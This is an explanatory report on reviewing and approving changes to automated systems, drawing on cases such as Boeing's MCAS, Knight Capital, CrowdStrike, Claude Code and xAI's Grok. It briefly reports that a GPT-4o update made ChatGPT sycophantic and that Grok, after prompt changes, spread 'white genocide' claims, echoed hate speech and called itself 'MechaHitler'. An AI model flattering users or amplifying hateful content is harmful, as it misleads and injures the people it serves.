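# Human review and accountability when releasing changes to automated systems

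## What a release decision is and what has to be decided

Organisations that run automated systems often change them. Engineers correct a fault in trading software, retrain the model that steers a driverless car, reword a chatbot's standing instructions, or give an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as sending email) access to another database. Each time, somebody has to make a *release decision* about whether the changed system may reach the people who depend on it. A *release* means letting a change affect real users or the outside world, and the *release candidate* is the exact version submitted for approval.

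Release decisions are frequent, and many failures begin with them. Google reported up to 70 launches a week in *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*. Its engineers trace a majority of its incidents to the release of a new program or configuration, according to *Canarying Releases*. Some faults appear only in production, when the program is in real use. Hilton (2017) wrote in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's reliability engineers therefore assume any new release may contain bugs. An organization can't avoid this risk by refusing all changes, because repairs and security patches are changes too.

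### What counts as a change

ITIL 4, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines a change broadly as adding, altering or removing "anything that could have a direct or indirect effect on services" (quoted by AWS in *Change enablement in ITIL®4*). Google defines a launch more narrowly, as new code that alters an application in a way outsiders can see. The broad sense is more useful here, so in this report a *change* is any alteration to a system in use, whether to a model's weights, the instructions given to a model, code, settings, data or permissions.

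Weights are the numbers in a model that are set during training. New weights can change the model's behaviour everywhere at once while the surrounding program stays the same. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, supplies examples of a setting, a piece of code and an instruction, all from the spring of 2026. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, gave the dates:

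- On March 4 it lowered a default setting, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, from high to medium. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.
- On March 26 it released code meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had stood idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again on every later turn, and the model lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. The bug had got past several human and automated reviews. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.
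- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first word) to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had turned up no *regression*, meaning something that the old version did properly and the new version does worse. A broader set of tests then turned one up, a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the line came out on April 20.

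Changes to data attract less suspicion than changes to code. On June 12, 2025, someone at Google inserted a policy entry with blank fields into the database behind a service that checks customers' quotas. The entry spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking software. According to the incident report quoted in Willison (2025), the faulty code had been released region by region two weeks earlier without trouble, because no policy entry had yet caused it to run. Google said that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually, would have exposed the fault in staging (ITPro, *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*).

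Finally, permissions determine what people and programs may see and do inside a system. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites, widened some accounts' access to information about its database tables. A routine query then returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file read by a machine-learning bot detector. The larger file exceeded a limit built into the software that routes traffic, and the software failed. For about three hours on November 18, 2025, visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Neither the blank policy entry nor the wider access would count as a launch under Google's definition, so a review process built around new code could have let both through without review.

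The US standards institute NIST warns in its 2018 risk management framework for information systems that organisations can find it hard to detect changes made by external providers. A firm that builds on another company's model may have no release decision to make, because it does not know that the model has changed.

### From proposal to monitoring

In OpenAI's account of how it updates ChatGPT, developers usually try out many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one candidate. They test the candidate on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, without real users. Many of the results are *aggregate metrics*, single numbers that summarize performance over many cases, such as accuracy or average user rating. A candidate with a good average can still produce *negative flips*, individual cases that the old version got right and the new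 version gets wrong.

Experienced staff at OpenAI then spend considerable time talking with each new model, partly to catch what the automated tests have missed. The company also runs safety tests with *blocking criteria*, requirements that stop the release if the model fails them, however well it does elsewhere. If the model seems to be an improvement, it goes into an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The company then decides whether to launch it.

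By the definition above, though, the A/B test is a release. Real users receive the candidate before anyone has approved it for everybody, so a smaller, often less formal release decision comes before the main one. Similarly, a model used by a company's own staff already has real users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for models in research, internal deployment and external deployment.

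An approved change rarely goes to everyone at once. In a *staged release*, a small share of users or machines gets it first, and the operators widen the share only if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first stage a *canary*. Google releases changes this way because test environments never match production exactly and tests never cover every situation. Its engineers compare the canary with the rest of the service, and if the error rates differ too much, they pause the release, return the system to its earlier version (a *rollback*) or have someone investigate. Operators keep monitoring after the last stage because a fault like the one in Google's quota service can go unnoticed in a fully released program until a particular input triggers it.

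### Review, supervision and investigation

People use "human oversight" to mean three kinds of work done at different times. In review before release, a reviewer examines a candidate version and its test results, and the decision applies to every case that version later handles. In supervision, a person checks individual outputs of a system already in service, as when a claims handler confirms or overturns each refusal that a program proposes. In investigation, people start from a failure and work back to its cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 treats the three separately, with evaluations before deployment, automated detection and human review after launch, and incident investigations that establish root cause, scope and impact.

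Treating supervision of outputs as a release review can leave problems undetected. Suppose a bank replaces its credit model, and a regulator asks how it checked the new version. The bank replies that a clerk looks at every refusal. The clerk may well catch a wrong refusal, but will hardly notice that the new version refuses slightly more applicants from one district than the old one did, because the pattern appears only when someone compares the two versions over many cases. Outputs still need supervision after a release review, since no reviewer can foresee each one.

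In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, an account of how the driverless-taxi company Waymo approves new versions, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) complain of a related confusion in the driverless-car industry, where people often mix up safety analysis before deployment with analysis after it. Before deployment, the evidence is a prediction based on simulation, closed courses and test drives, and afterwards it is a record of what the cars did. The release decision has to rest on the prediction and whatever the records of earlier versions add to it. Later observation may or may not confirm the prediction.

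### Doing, advising and answering

Developers build the change and usually test it. A *reviewer* examines it and gives advice. The *accountable decision-maker* is the named person or body that approves the release and must answer for the result. In a small team, one person may fill all these roles, which makes them easy to confuse, but each carries different duties. A reviewer who reports no faults has not agreed to bear the consequences if one turns up.

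In US federal practice, the person who accepts a system's risk is the *authorizing official*, which NIST's glossary defines as a senior official with the authority to formally assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Others supply assessments and advice, but under the 2018 framework the acceptance of risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization". Waymo also separates advice from approval, in three tiers. The specialists who own each test method write reports, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the release and is accountable for the process.

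The decision-maker accepts *residual risk*, the risk that remains after tests and safeguards. NIST states that some risk always remains, whatever the organisation does. Approving a release therefore means judging that the remaining risk is tolerable. This is a weaker claim than saying the change is safe, but it is harder to make honestly because someone has to judge how large the remaining risk is.

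AWS describes a different ideal, "you build it, you run it", in which development teams become fully accountable for the quality of their code and the service it supports. This gives the release decision to the people who know the change best, but it also means they judge their own work.

### What an approval contains

Favarò and colleagues insist that approval settles how a version may be released as well as whether it may be. Waymo's board can exclude a driving condition, such as denser fog, from the release, set the dates when successive parts of the fleet receive the version, cap the total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities according to how well the company understands each one.

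The mileage cap shows why such terms matter. If a version has a predicted rate of *r* serious collisions per million miles and the fleet may drive *m* million miles on it, the expected number of serious collisions is *r* × *m*. At a rate of 0.1 (an invented figure), lowering the cap from two million miles to half a million reduces the expected number from 0.2 to 0.05 without any change to the car. The cap also limits the damage if the estimate of *r* is wrong, which is a serious possibility with a new version.

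Other approvals can expire or be reconsidered. Under the NIST framework, the official sets terms and conditions and an end date for the authorisation, or else reviews the risk at fixed intervals and can withdraw consent. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's most severe risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Further training that materially changes the model's capabilities can reopen the question.

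Both companies describe their own procedures, and a written procedure is weak evidence of how a board behaves when a deadline is near. Waymo does report that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, but it gives no details, and its paper leaves out the numerical targets a version must meet.

### The questions an approver must be able to answer

Anyone who approves a change should be able to say what it can affect, how bad a fault could be, what evidence supports those judgements, who decides whether to release it and how to stop it. The cases above show how easily an organisation can lack an answer to one of these seemingly basic questions.

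The *scope of harm* of a change is how many people or things a fault in it could affect, how badly and for how long. Engineers call this the "blast radius". At Cloudflare, an adjustment to database access caused trouble because it affected the software that routes traffic for the whole network, through a file that belonged to another product. The size of the edit is a poor guide to the scope of harm, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012.

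The regional rollout of code for Google's quota service appeared to show that the code was sound, but it never ran the part that later failed, so it could not have revealed the fault. An organization also needs to settle who decides on a release, and by what standard, before it sees the results. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a version that everyone wants to ship.

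Stopping a bad change can take a long time even when a rollback is available. Cloudflare's engineers saw the first errors on customer traffic at 11:28 and at first suspected an attack. They stopped the spread of the bad file at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again six minutes later. An earlier version of the file had existed throughout, but the engineers spent most of the three hours working out what to roll back and taking interim measures to limit the damage.

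AI systems make nearly all of this harder, and OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A model's behaviour is learned, so a reviewer cannot read new weights line by line to see what has changed, and even a plain-text instruction can have effects that nobody predicted from its wording. Anthropic's line about short answers caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. People can also type anything into a chatbot, and a fixed test set samples very little of it. For similar reasons, OpenAI treats a model's performance in a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what it may do in use. One version also serves millions of people, so a mistake that a single employee would make now and then will recur wherever the same conditions do.

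Monitoring is also harder because a model's answers vary, and users' opinions of them vary more. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026. At first it could not tell them from ordinary feedback, and neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Its three changes had reached different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The last of them stayed in place until April 20.

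## Working out what a change can affect

A release review begins with *impact analysis*, a search for everything the change can affect. This analysis ends with a decision about how much review the change needs. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later, because testers and reviewers mostly check the parts of the system that the analysis identified.

The work has four steps:

1. List every difference between the release candidate and the last approved version, whether or not it is in the code.
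2. Trace the dependencies in both directions, to the parts that use whatever has changed and to the parts that it relies on.
3. Go through the assumptions behind the earlier approval and check that each one still holds.
4. Assign a level of review.

The comparison has to be with the last *approved* version, because a comparison with yesterday's build misses any changes developers made before then. Tracing dependencies could have led Cloudflare's engineers from a database permission to the bot detector's file, and from there to the limit in the routing software. Checking assumptions is the hardest step. An assumption is not a component, so a tool can list it only if somebody wrote it down, and even then somebody has to remember to reread it. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-documented case of a company that traced dependencies in only one direction and did not recheck its old assumptions.

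### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a later version of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it new engines and a somewhat different shape, which put it at risk of failing federal handling requirements in tight turns at high speed. To address this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grew too large, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

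A Lion Air MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which has the most detailed technical findings on how Boeing and the FAA had handled the software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020), prepared by the committee's Democratic majority staff, adds Boeing's internal emails.

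Boeing first designed MCAS to act only above a certain g-force, in conditions that airline flights do not normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation.

Boeing had analysed possible failures using Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, in which a lookup table held values for high speeds only. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speeds were the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no new safety assessment.

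Some arithmetic shows why that was wrong. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would travel 0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees in that time, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, if the rate was the same, the stabiliser would have stopped after 0.6 / 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds, whatever the pilot did. Under the new limit of 2.5 degrees, it could keep moving for 2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds. For a single activation, the pilot's reaction time had been almost irrelevant, but now it was the main thing limiting the movement, even though Boeing's assumption about it hadn't changed.

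The assumption about how quickly pilots would respond was doubtful. The panel found no studies to support the FAA guidance it came from. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing cited this in internal records from 2015 onwards but never told the FAA, and no specific rule required it to. Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, since the crew would put the aircraft back in trim after each, but on the Lion Air flight MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

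The formal assessment of changes did not cover the sensor, for a different reason. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft must assess the change and the "areas affected by the change". The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not alter them, so they lay outside the assessment. But MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time. A false reading that would once have produced wrong displays and a stall warning could now also move the tail. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", the other direction in the second step above.

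An analysis of combined failures might have caught the problem, but for these sensors Boeing had examined only what it took to be the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other wrong. It had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore left out what MCAS would do if a single sensor gave a false reading, which is more likely than two failures at once. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's engineers had asked about a faulty sensor in emails in 2015 and 2016. Participants in a June 2016 review meeting concluded that other systems would also react to such a failure, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that MCAS needed no redesign.

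Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a function with the same name. But the tanker's version used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power, and the pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

It is disputed how far Boeing deliberately played down the change. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record employees' concern that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and their plan to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. On the morning of March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved the more powerful version. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and an official who knew nothing of the redesign agreed. The committee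 could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign. Boeing says it told regulators about MCAS many times, by name, and called it new. The international panel judged that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in force when they classed the MAX as a modified 737 rather than a new type. The case is instructive whatever Boeing's motive, because the gap after Revision C is documented and an honest team working to the same rules could have left it there.

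### When the change is a few lines of text

Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggest that edits to a chatbot's system prompt sometimes need a full review, even though the prompt may be only a page long and the edits look trivial compared with redesigning a flight control. Both incidents involved Grok, a chatbot that replies to people who mention it on the social network X.

On May 14, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. In a statement included in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response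 on a political topic. This person had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised further checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its prompts so that outsiders could comment on every change. It had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The July incident was worse and had a less obvious cause. Grok praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a change in code *upstream* of the bot, meaning code that runs earlier and passes its output along. The change went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and unintentionally added a set of old, discarded instructions to what Grok received. xAI's longer statement, copied in *Groks instructies* (2025), gives all 11 of them. Most look harmless, such as an instruction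 to reply in the language of the post. Staff removed and varied lines and found three that mattered. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Under these instructions, Grok tended to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on July 8, after about 16 hours.

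The underlying language model did not change. xAI says it normally runs many tests on each new model, then connects the model to the bot and tests the two together with the prompt. It has not said whether the upstream change went through any of these tests. A reviewer who read only the edited code might well have seen a change in how the program handled posts, but no instructions. A better check would be to have the old and new versions each assemble the complete text that reaches the model, then compare the two texts line by line. The comparison takes a computer almost no time, and 11 extra instructions would be hard to miss.

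Publishing the prompts did not help in July because, as Willison noticed, the text that xAI blamed was not in the history of its published prompts. The incident also has a second possible cause, and either one amounts to a few sentences of instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had openly told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed that line on July 8. xAI's experiments point to the appended text, but the company gave no figures from them, and the published line resembles one of the three it blamed.

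### Choosing the level of review

If the size of an edit is a poor guide, the level of review has to depend on the findings from the first three steps. The scheme below is one way to set that level.

| Level | When it fits | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The organisation has made this kind of change many times, knows what depends on it and can reverse it quickly. | Automatic tests and a record of the change, under an approval given in advance |
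| Focused | Behaviour changes, but reviewers can name every part that the change reaches, and the earlier assumptions hold. | Tests of those parts, a comparison with the approved version and a reviewer from outside the team |
| Full | The system gains a function, more power to act or a new setting, an assumption has failed, or nobody can tell how far the effects go. | A fresh safety assessment of the whole system |

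The MCAS redesign gave the function more authority and a new range of speeds, and either change would put it in the bottom row. A line in a chatbot's system prompt is harder to assess. It applies to every conversation, so in principle its effects have no boundary, but a company that rewords its prompt several times a week can't repeat a complete safety assessment each time. A reasonable compromise is to run a broad set of automatic tests on every edit and keep the full review for lines that alter the bot's tone, the subjects it may discuss or the material it should trust. All three lines that xAI blamed would have required the full review.

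When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants less review. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review state this as a rule for aircraft: the whole aircraft counts as affected "until substantiated otherwise". A team may argue for a lighter review, but it has to show why the effects stop where it says they do. Urgent repairs can't wait for that argument, so teams usually release them after a short check and do the proper review afterwards. This works only if someone makes sure the later review happens.

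The person who assigns a change's level should not be someone who benefits from a low one. The FAA uses levels A to E to grade the training that pilots need when they move to a related aircraft. Level A may involve only reading a bulletin, while Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. One of the main goals of the MAX programme was to stay at Level B, and according to a problem statement in Boeing's tracking system, "every new buzzword" meant costs for the company and its airlines. The people describing MCAS had a reason to make it sound small before anyone had studied its effects. Software teams with a deadline have the same reason to understate their changes, on a smaller scale.

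### How regulators sort changes

Regulators face this problem across whole industries, and the FAA's categories fitted software badly. An aircraft needs a new type certificate only if a change is "substantial", and the official guidance on that word dealt with large structural changes. Neither new software nor a new role for the pilots counted as substantial. Three other regimes, for medical devices, AI systems and road vehicles, have categories written with software in mind.

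The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device obtain approval for future changes along with the device itself. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* in three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from additional makes of scanner, provided that each new version reaches a stated sensitivity on a stated set of test scans. If a version passes, the company can release it without a new submission. If it fails, or if the company wants to detect tumours as well, the plan does not cover the change and the ordinary rules apply. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued its final guidance for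 AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to repeat its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. A change to an AI system already on the market counts as one if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a modification takes on the provider's legal duties. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count, which is similar to the FDA's approach.

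The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission uses a cruder test for general-purpose models. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so an edit like those at xAI would never meet that threshold.

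UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates to road vehicles, puts more weight on the manufacturer's procedures. Before a manufacturer can get a vehicle type approved, it needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its *software update management system*. The system must include ways to identify how updated software interacts with other systems in the vehicle. For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval, affects other systems needed for safe driving, or adds or alters functions. The manufacturer must take any update that affects the approval back to the authority, but can release the rest under its own procedures. The regulation took effect in January 2021. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it,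 because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

Of the three methods, the FDA's gives the regulator the most say over the content of a change, because its staff read the plan and the pass marks beforehand. The UN regulation gives the regulator the least, because the authority has examined only a procedure. But under all three, the company is the first to judge whether a change fits the category that needs no further approval. Boeing made the same judgement when it left its assessment at Revision C, and an outside authority can correct such a judgement only if it learns of the change.

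### Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving changes in advance has several advantages. A maker that finds a weakness in its stroke detector can correct it in weeks, instead of making patients wait for a new submission. Like Waymo, the maker sets its pass criteria before it sees any results. Reviewers who can skip routine retrainings also have more time for unusual changes. Reviewing every change individually has a safety drawback too, because people who sign dozens of similar forms a week soon stop reading them.

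The main danger is that changes add up. Suppose a plan allows any update that lowers accuracy for a group of patients by no more than 1% relative to the previous version. After 20 such updates, accuracy for that group could have fallen to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of its original value, even though every update passed. Comparing each candidate with the last fully reviewed version, as well as the previous one, prevents this.

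Interactions between changes are harder to control. Ten changes make 45 possible pairs, and testing each change by itself covers none of them. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, so even a careful test of that line alone could have missed the problem.

The 737 is an extreme example of how changes accumulate. Parts of its design and certification date from 1967, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the Changed Product Rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects. It also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features. An organisation that approves changes in advance can limit how many accumulate before it reviews the whole system as if it were new. For example, it could do this review every year or after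 a fixed number of updates, whichever comes first.

Advance approval is therefore safest where the range is narrow and someone can measure whether a change has stayed inside it. The wording of the range also matters. Revision D of the MCAS requirements added some values to a lookup table. A plan that allowed Boeing to "adjust table values" would have permitted this, while one that capped the stabiliser's movement at 0.6 degrees and confined MCAS to high speeds would have ruled it out.

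## Estimating the harm a faulty change could do

Once a team knows what a change can affect, it can estimate how much harm a fault would do before anyone stopped it. The estimate only has to be precise enough for the team to distinguish ten injured people from ten thousand, and to see which precaution would reduce that number most.

### The basic estimate

If a fault strikes some uses of a system at random, the calculation is a single multiplication:

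harmful events = uses per hour × share of users exposed × chance of failure per use × hours until someone stops the change

Suppose a medical chatbot answers 1,000,000 questions an hour. A new version gives harmful advice once in 10,000 answers, and the company takes 72 hours to notice the problem and withdraw the version. If every user has the new version, it gives 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 72 = 7,200 harmful answers. If only 1% of users have it, it gives 72.

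The calculation assumes that the new version has the fault. To weigh the release's expected harm against its benefits, the company would also have to multiply the estimate by the probability of such a fault, which is usually the number it knows least about.

Failures also differ in severity. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful answers cost the user £10 in wasted medicine, and the other one leads to a hospital stay costing £50,000. At full release, 7,128 minor failures would cost about £71,000 and 72 serious ones would cost £3.6 million. The serious failures are 1% of the total but account for 98% of the cost, so a precise overall failure rate is of little use if the team has only guessed at the serious share. Because money is a crude measure of illness, a team may prefer to count deaths, injuries and losses separately.

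Google's reliability engineers use a similar calculation to rank the risks to a service. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown adds the average time to detect a failure to the average time to repair it, then multiplies by the number of failures a year and the share of users affected. Keeping the two times separate is useful. In *Are your SLOs realistic?*, Sachto (2022) describes a release that breaks a small set of requests. Nobody notices for a day, and then engineers quickly roll it back. A better alarm could shorten that failure by most of a day, but a faster rollback would barely shorten it.

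Brown warns against treating such figures as precise and recommends aiming for the right order of magnitude. Because the estimates are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If the true failure rate and the time needed to stop the change are each three times their estimates, the harm will be nine times what the team expected.

The four quantities also affect one another. In the chatbot example, a full release produces 100 harmful answers an hour, and a 1% release produces one. If each harmful answer leads to one complaint and staff recognise the problem after 50 complaints, they need half an hour with the full release and 50 hours with the 1% release. Either way, 50 people have received bad advice by then. Harm still builds up a hundred times more slowly during the repair with the smaller release, but that release prevents much less harm than you would calculate from the simple formula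 unless someone watches the exposed users closely.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

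Knight's order router, SMARS, took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop sending child orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

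In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was to open on August 1. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work because no written procedure required it.

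The first orders carrying the flag arrived on August 1. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse by activating Power Peg there too. By the end, 212 parent orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion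 of others.

If each parent order counts as one use, the defective code handled 212 uses in three quarters of an hour, or about 283 an hour, and nearly all of them failed. The formula therefore gives about 212 harmful events. This count understates the harm, because each order led to an average of about 19,000 trades and a loss of $2.2 million, and both figures kept growing until someone stopped the router. When a system can repeat a harmful action without limit, it makes more sense to estimate the loss per minute, which at Knight was about $10 million.

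An automatic limit would have capped that loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. If anyone had acted on the emails before 9:30, there would have been no harm at all.

Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

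### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software to large organisations. Its Falcon sensor runs on their computers, partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company updates the sensor in two ways. In 2024, it released new sensor code first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released *Rapid Response Content*, the files that specify which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for, without these stages. The company regarded these files as configuration data and wanted to release them fast because attackers change their methods quickly.

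CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor feature whose definition listed 21 input fields, while the sensor's code supplied only 20. The company had added the feature in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The mismatch had no effect for months because all 12 automated test cases, and the first files that CrowdStrike sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never needed to read that field.

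On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a real pattern in that field. Its validator, a program that checks each file before publication, was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, and it passed the file. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value on customers' machines, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The company had relied on a March stress test, "trust in the checks" performed by the validator, and the success of four earlier files. These looked like three independent pieces of support for the release, but none covered the case that mattered. The March test and the earlier files had never made the sensor read field 21, and the validator had the number of inputs wrong.

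Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Over 78 minutes, or 1.3 hours, this comes to about 6.5 million machines an hour. The share exposed was 1, since any online computer with a recent version of the sensor could receive the file, and the chance of failure was close to 1 for those that did. The formula gives 6.5 million × 1 × 1 × 1.3 ≈ 8.5 million. Because nearly every use failed, withdrawing the update in 78 minutes could not help much, though that is fast by most standards for a worldwide update. If the file had gone to 1% of the machines in that time, about 85,000 would have crashed.

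### What the estimate leaves out

The chatbot calculation treats failures as independent. Over 72 hours the chatbot gives 72 million answers, and if each has a separate one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, the total will almost certainly be between 6,900 and 7,500. If there is instead a one-in-10,000 chance of a single fault that makes every answer harmful, the expected number is still 7,200, but the actual number will be either zero or 72 million. CrowdStrike's fault was of this kind, as faults in shared software often are. An average describes such a risk poorly, because a hospital that can cope with a few broken computers a day may not be able to cope with losing all of them in one morning.

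Harm also spreads through other systems. The 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft pointed out that many belonged to enterprises that run critical services. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. A count of crashed computers leaves out the people who depended on them, such as passengers waiting at a check-in desk. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) argues in *When digital systems fail* that digital failures can spill over faster and more widely than existing frameworks can manage. It calls for mapping the dependencies between sectors, which no single software company could do alone.

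Most of those passengers had never chosen CrowdStrike and gained little from a slightly quicker update to its detection patterns. Knight's orders likewise affected traders who had no dealings with the firm. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half of the trades in them. As a result, some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. These gains and losses might roughly cancel in a total, but the gains did not help the people who lost. An approver can estimate the harm to non-customers separately, and ask whether the release would be acceptable to someone who bears the risk and gets none of the benefit.

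### Harm that rollback cannot undo

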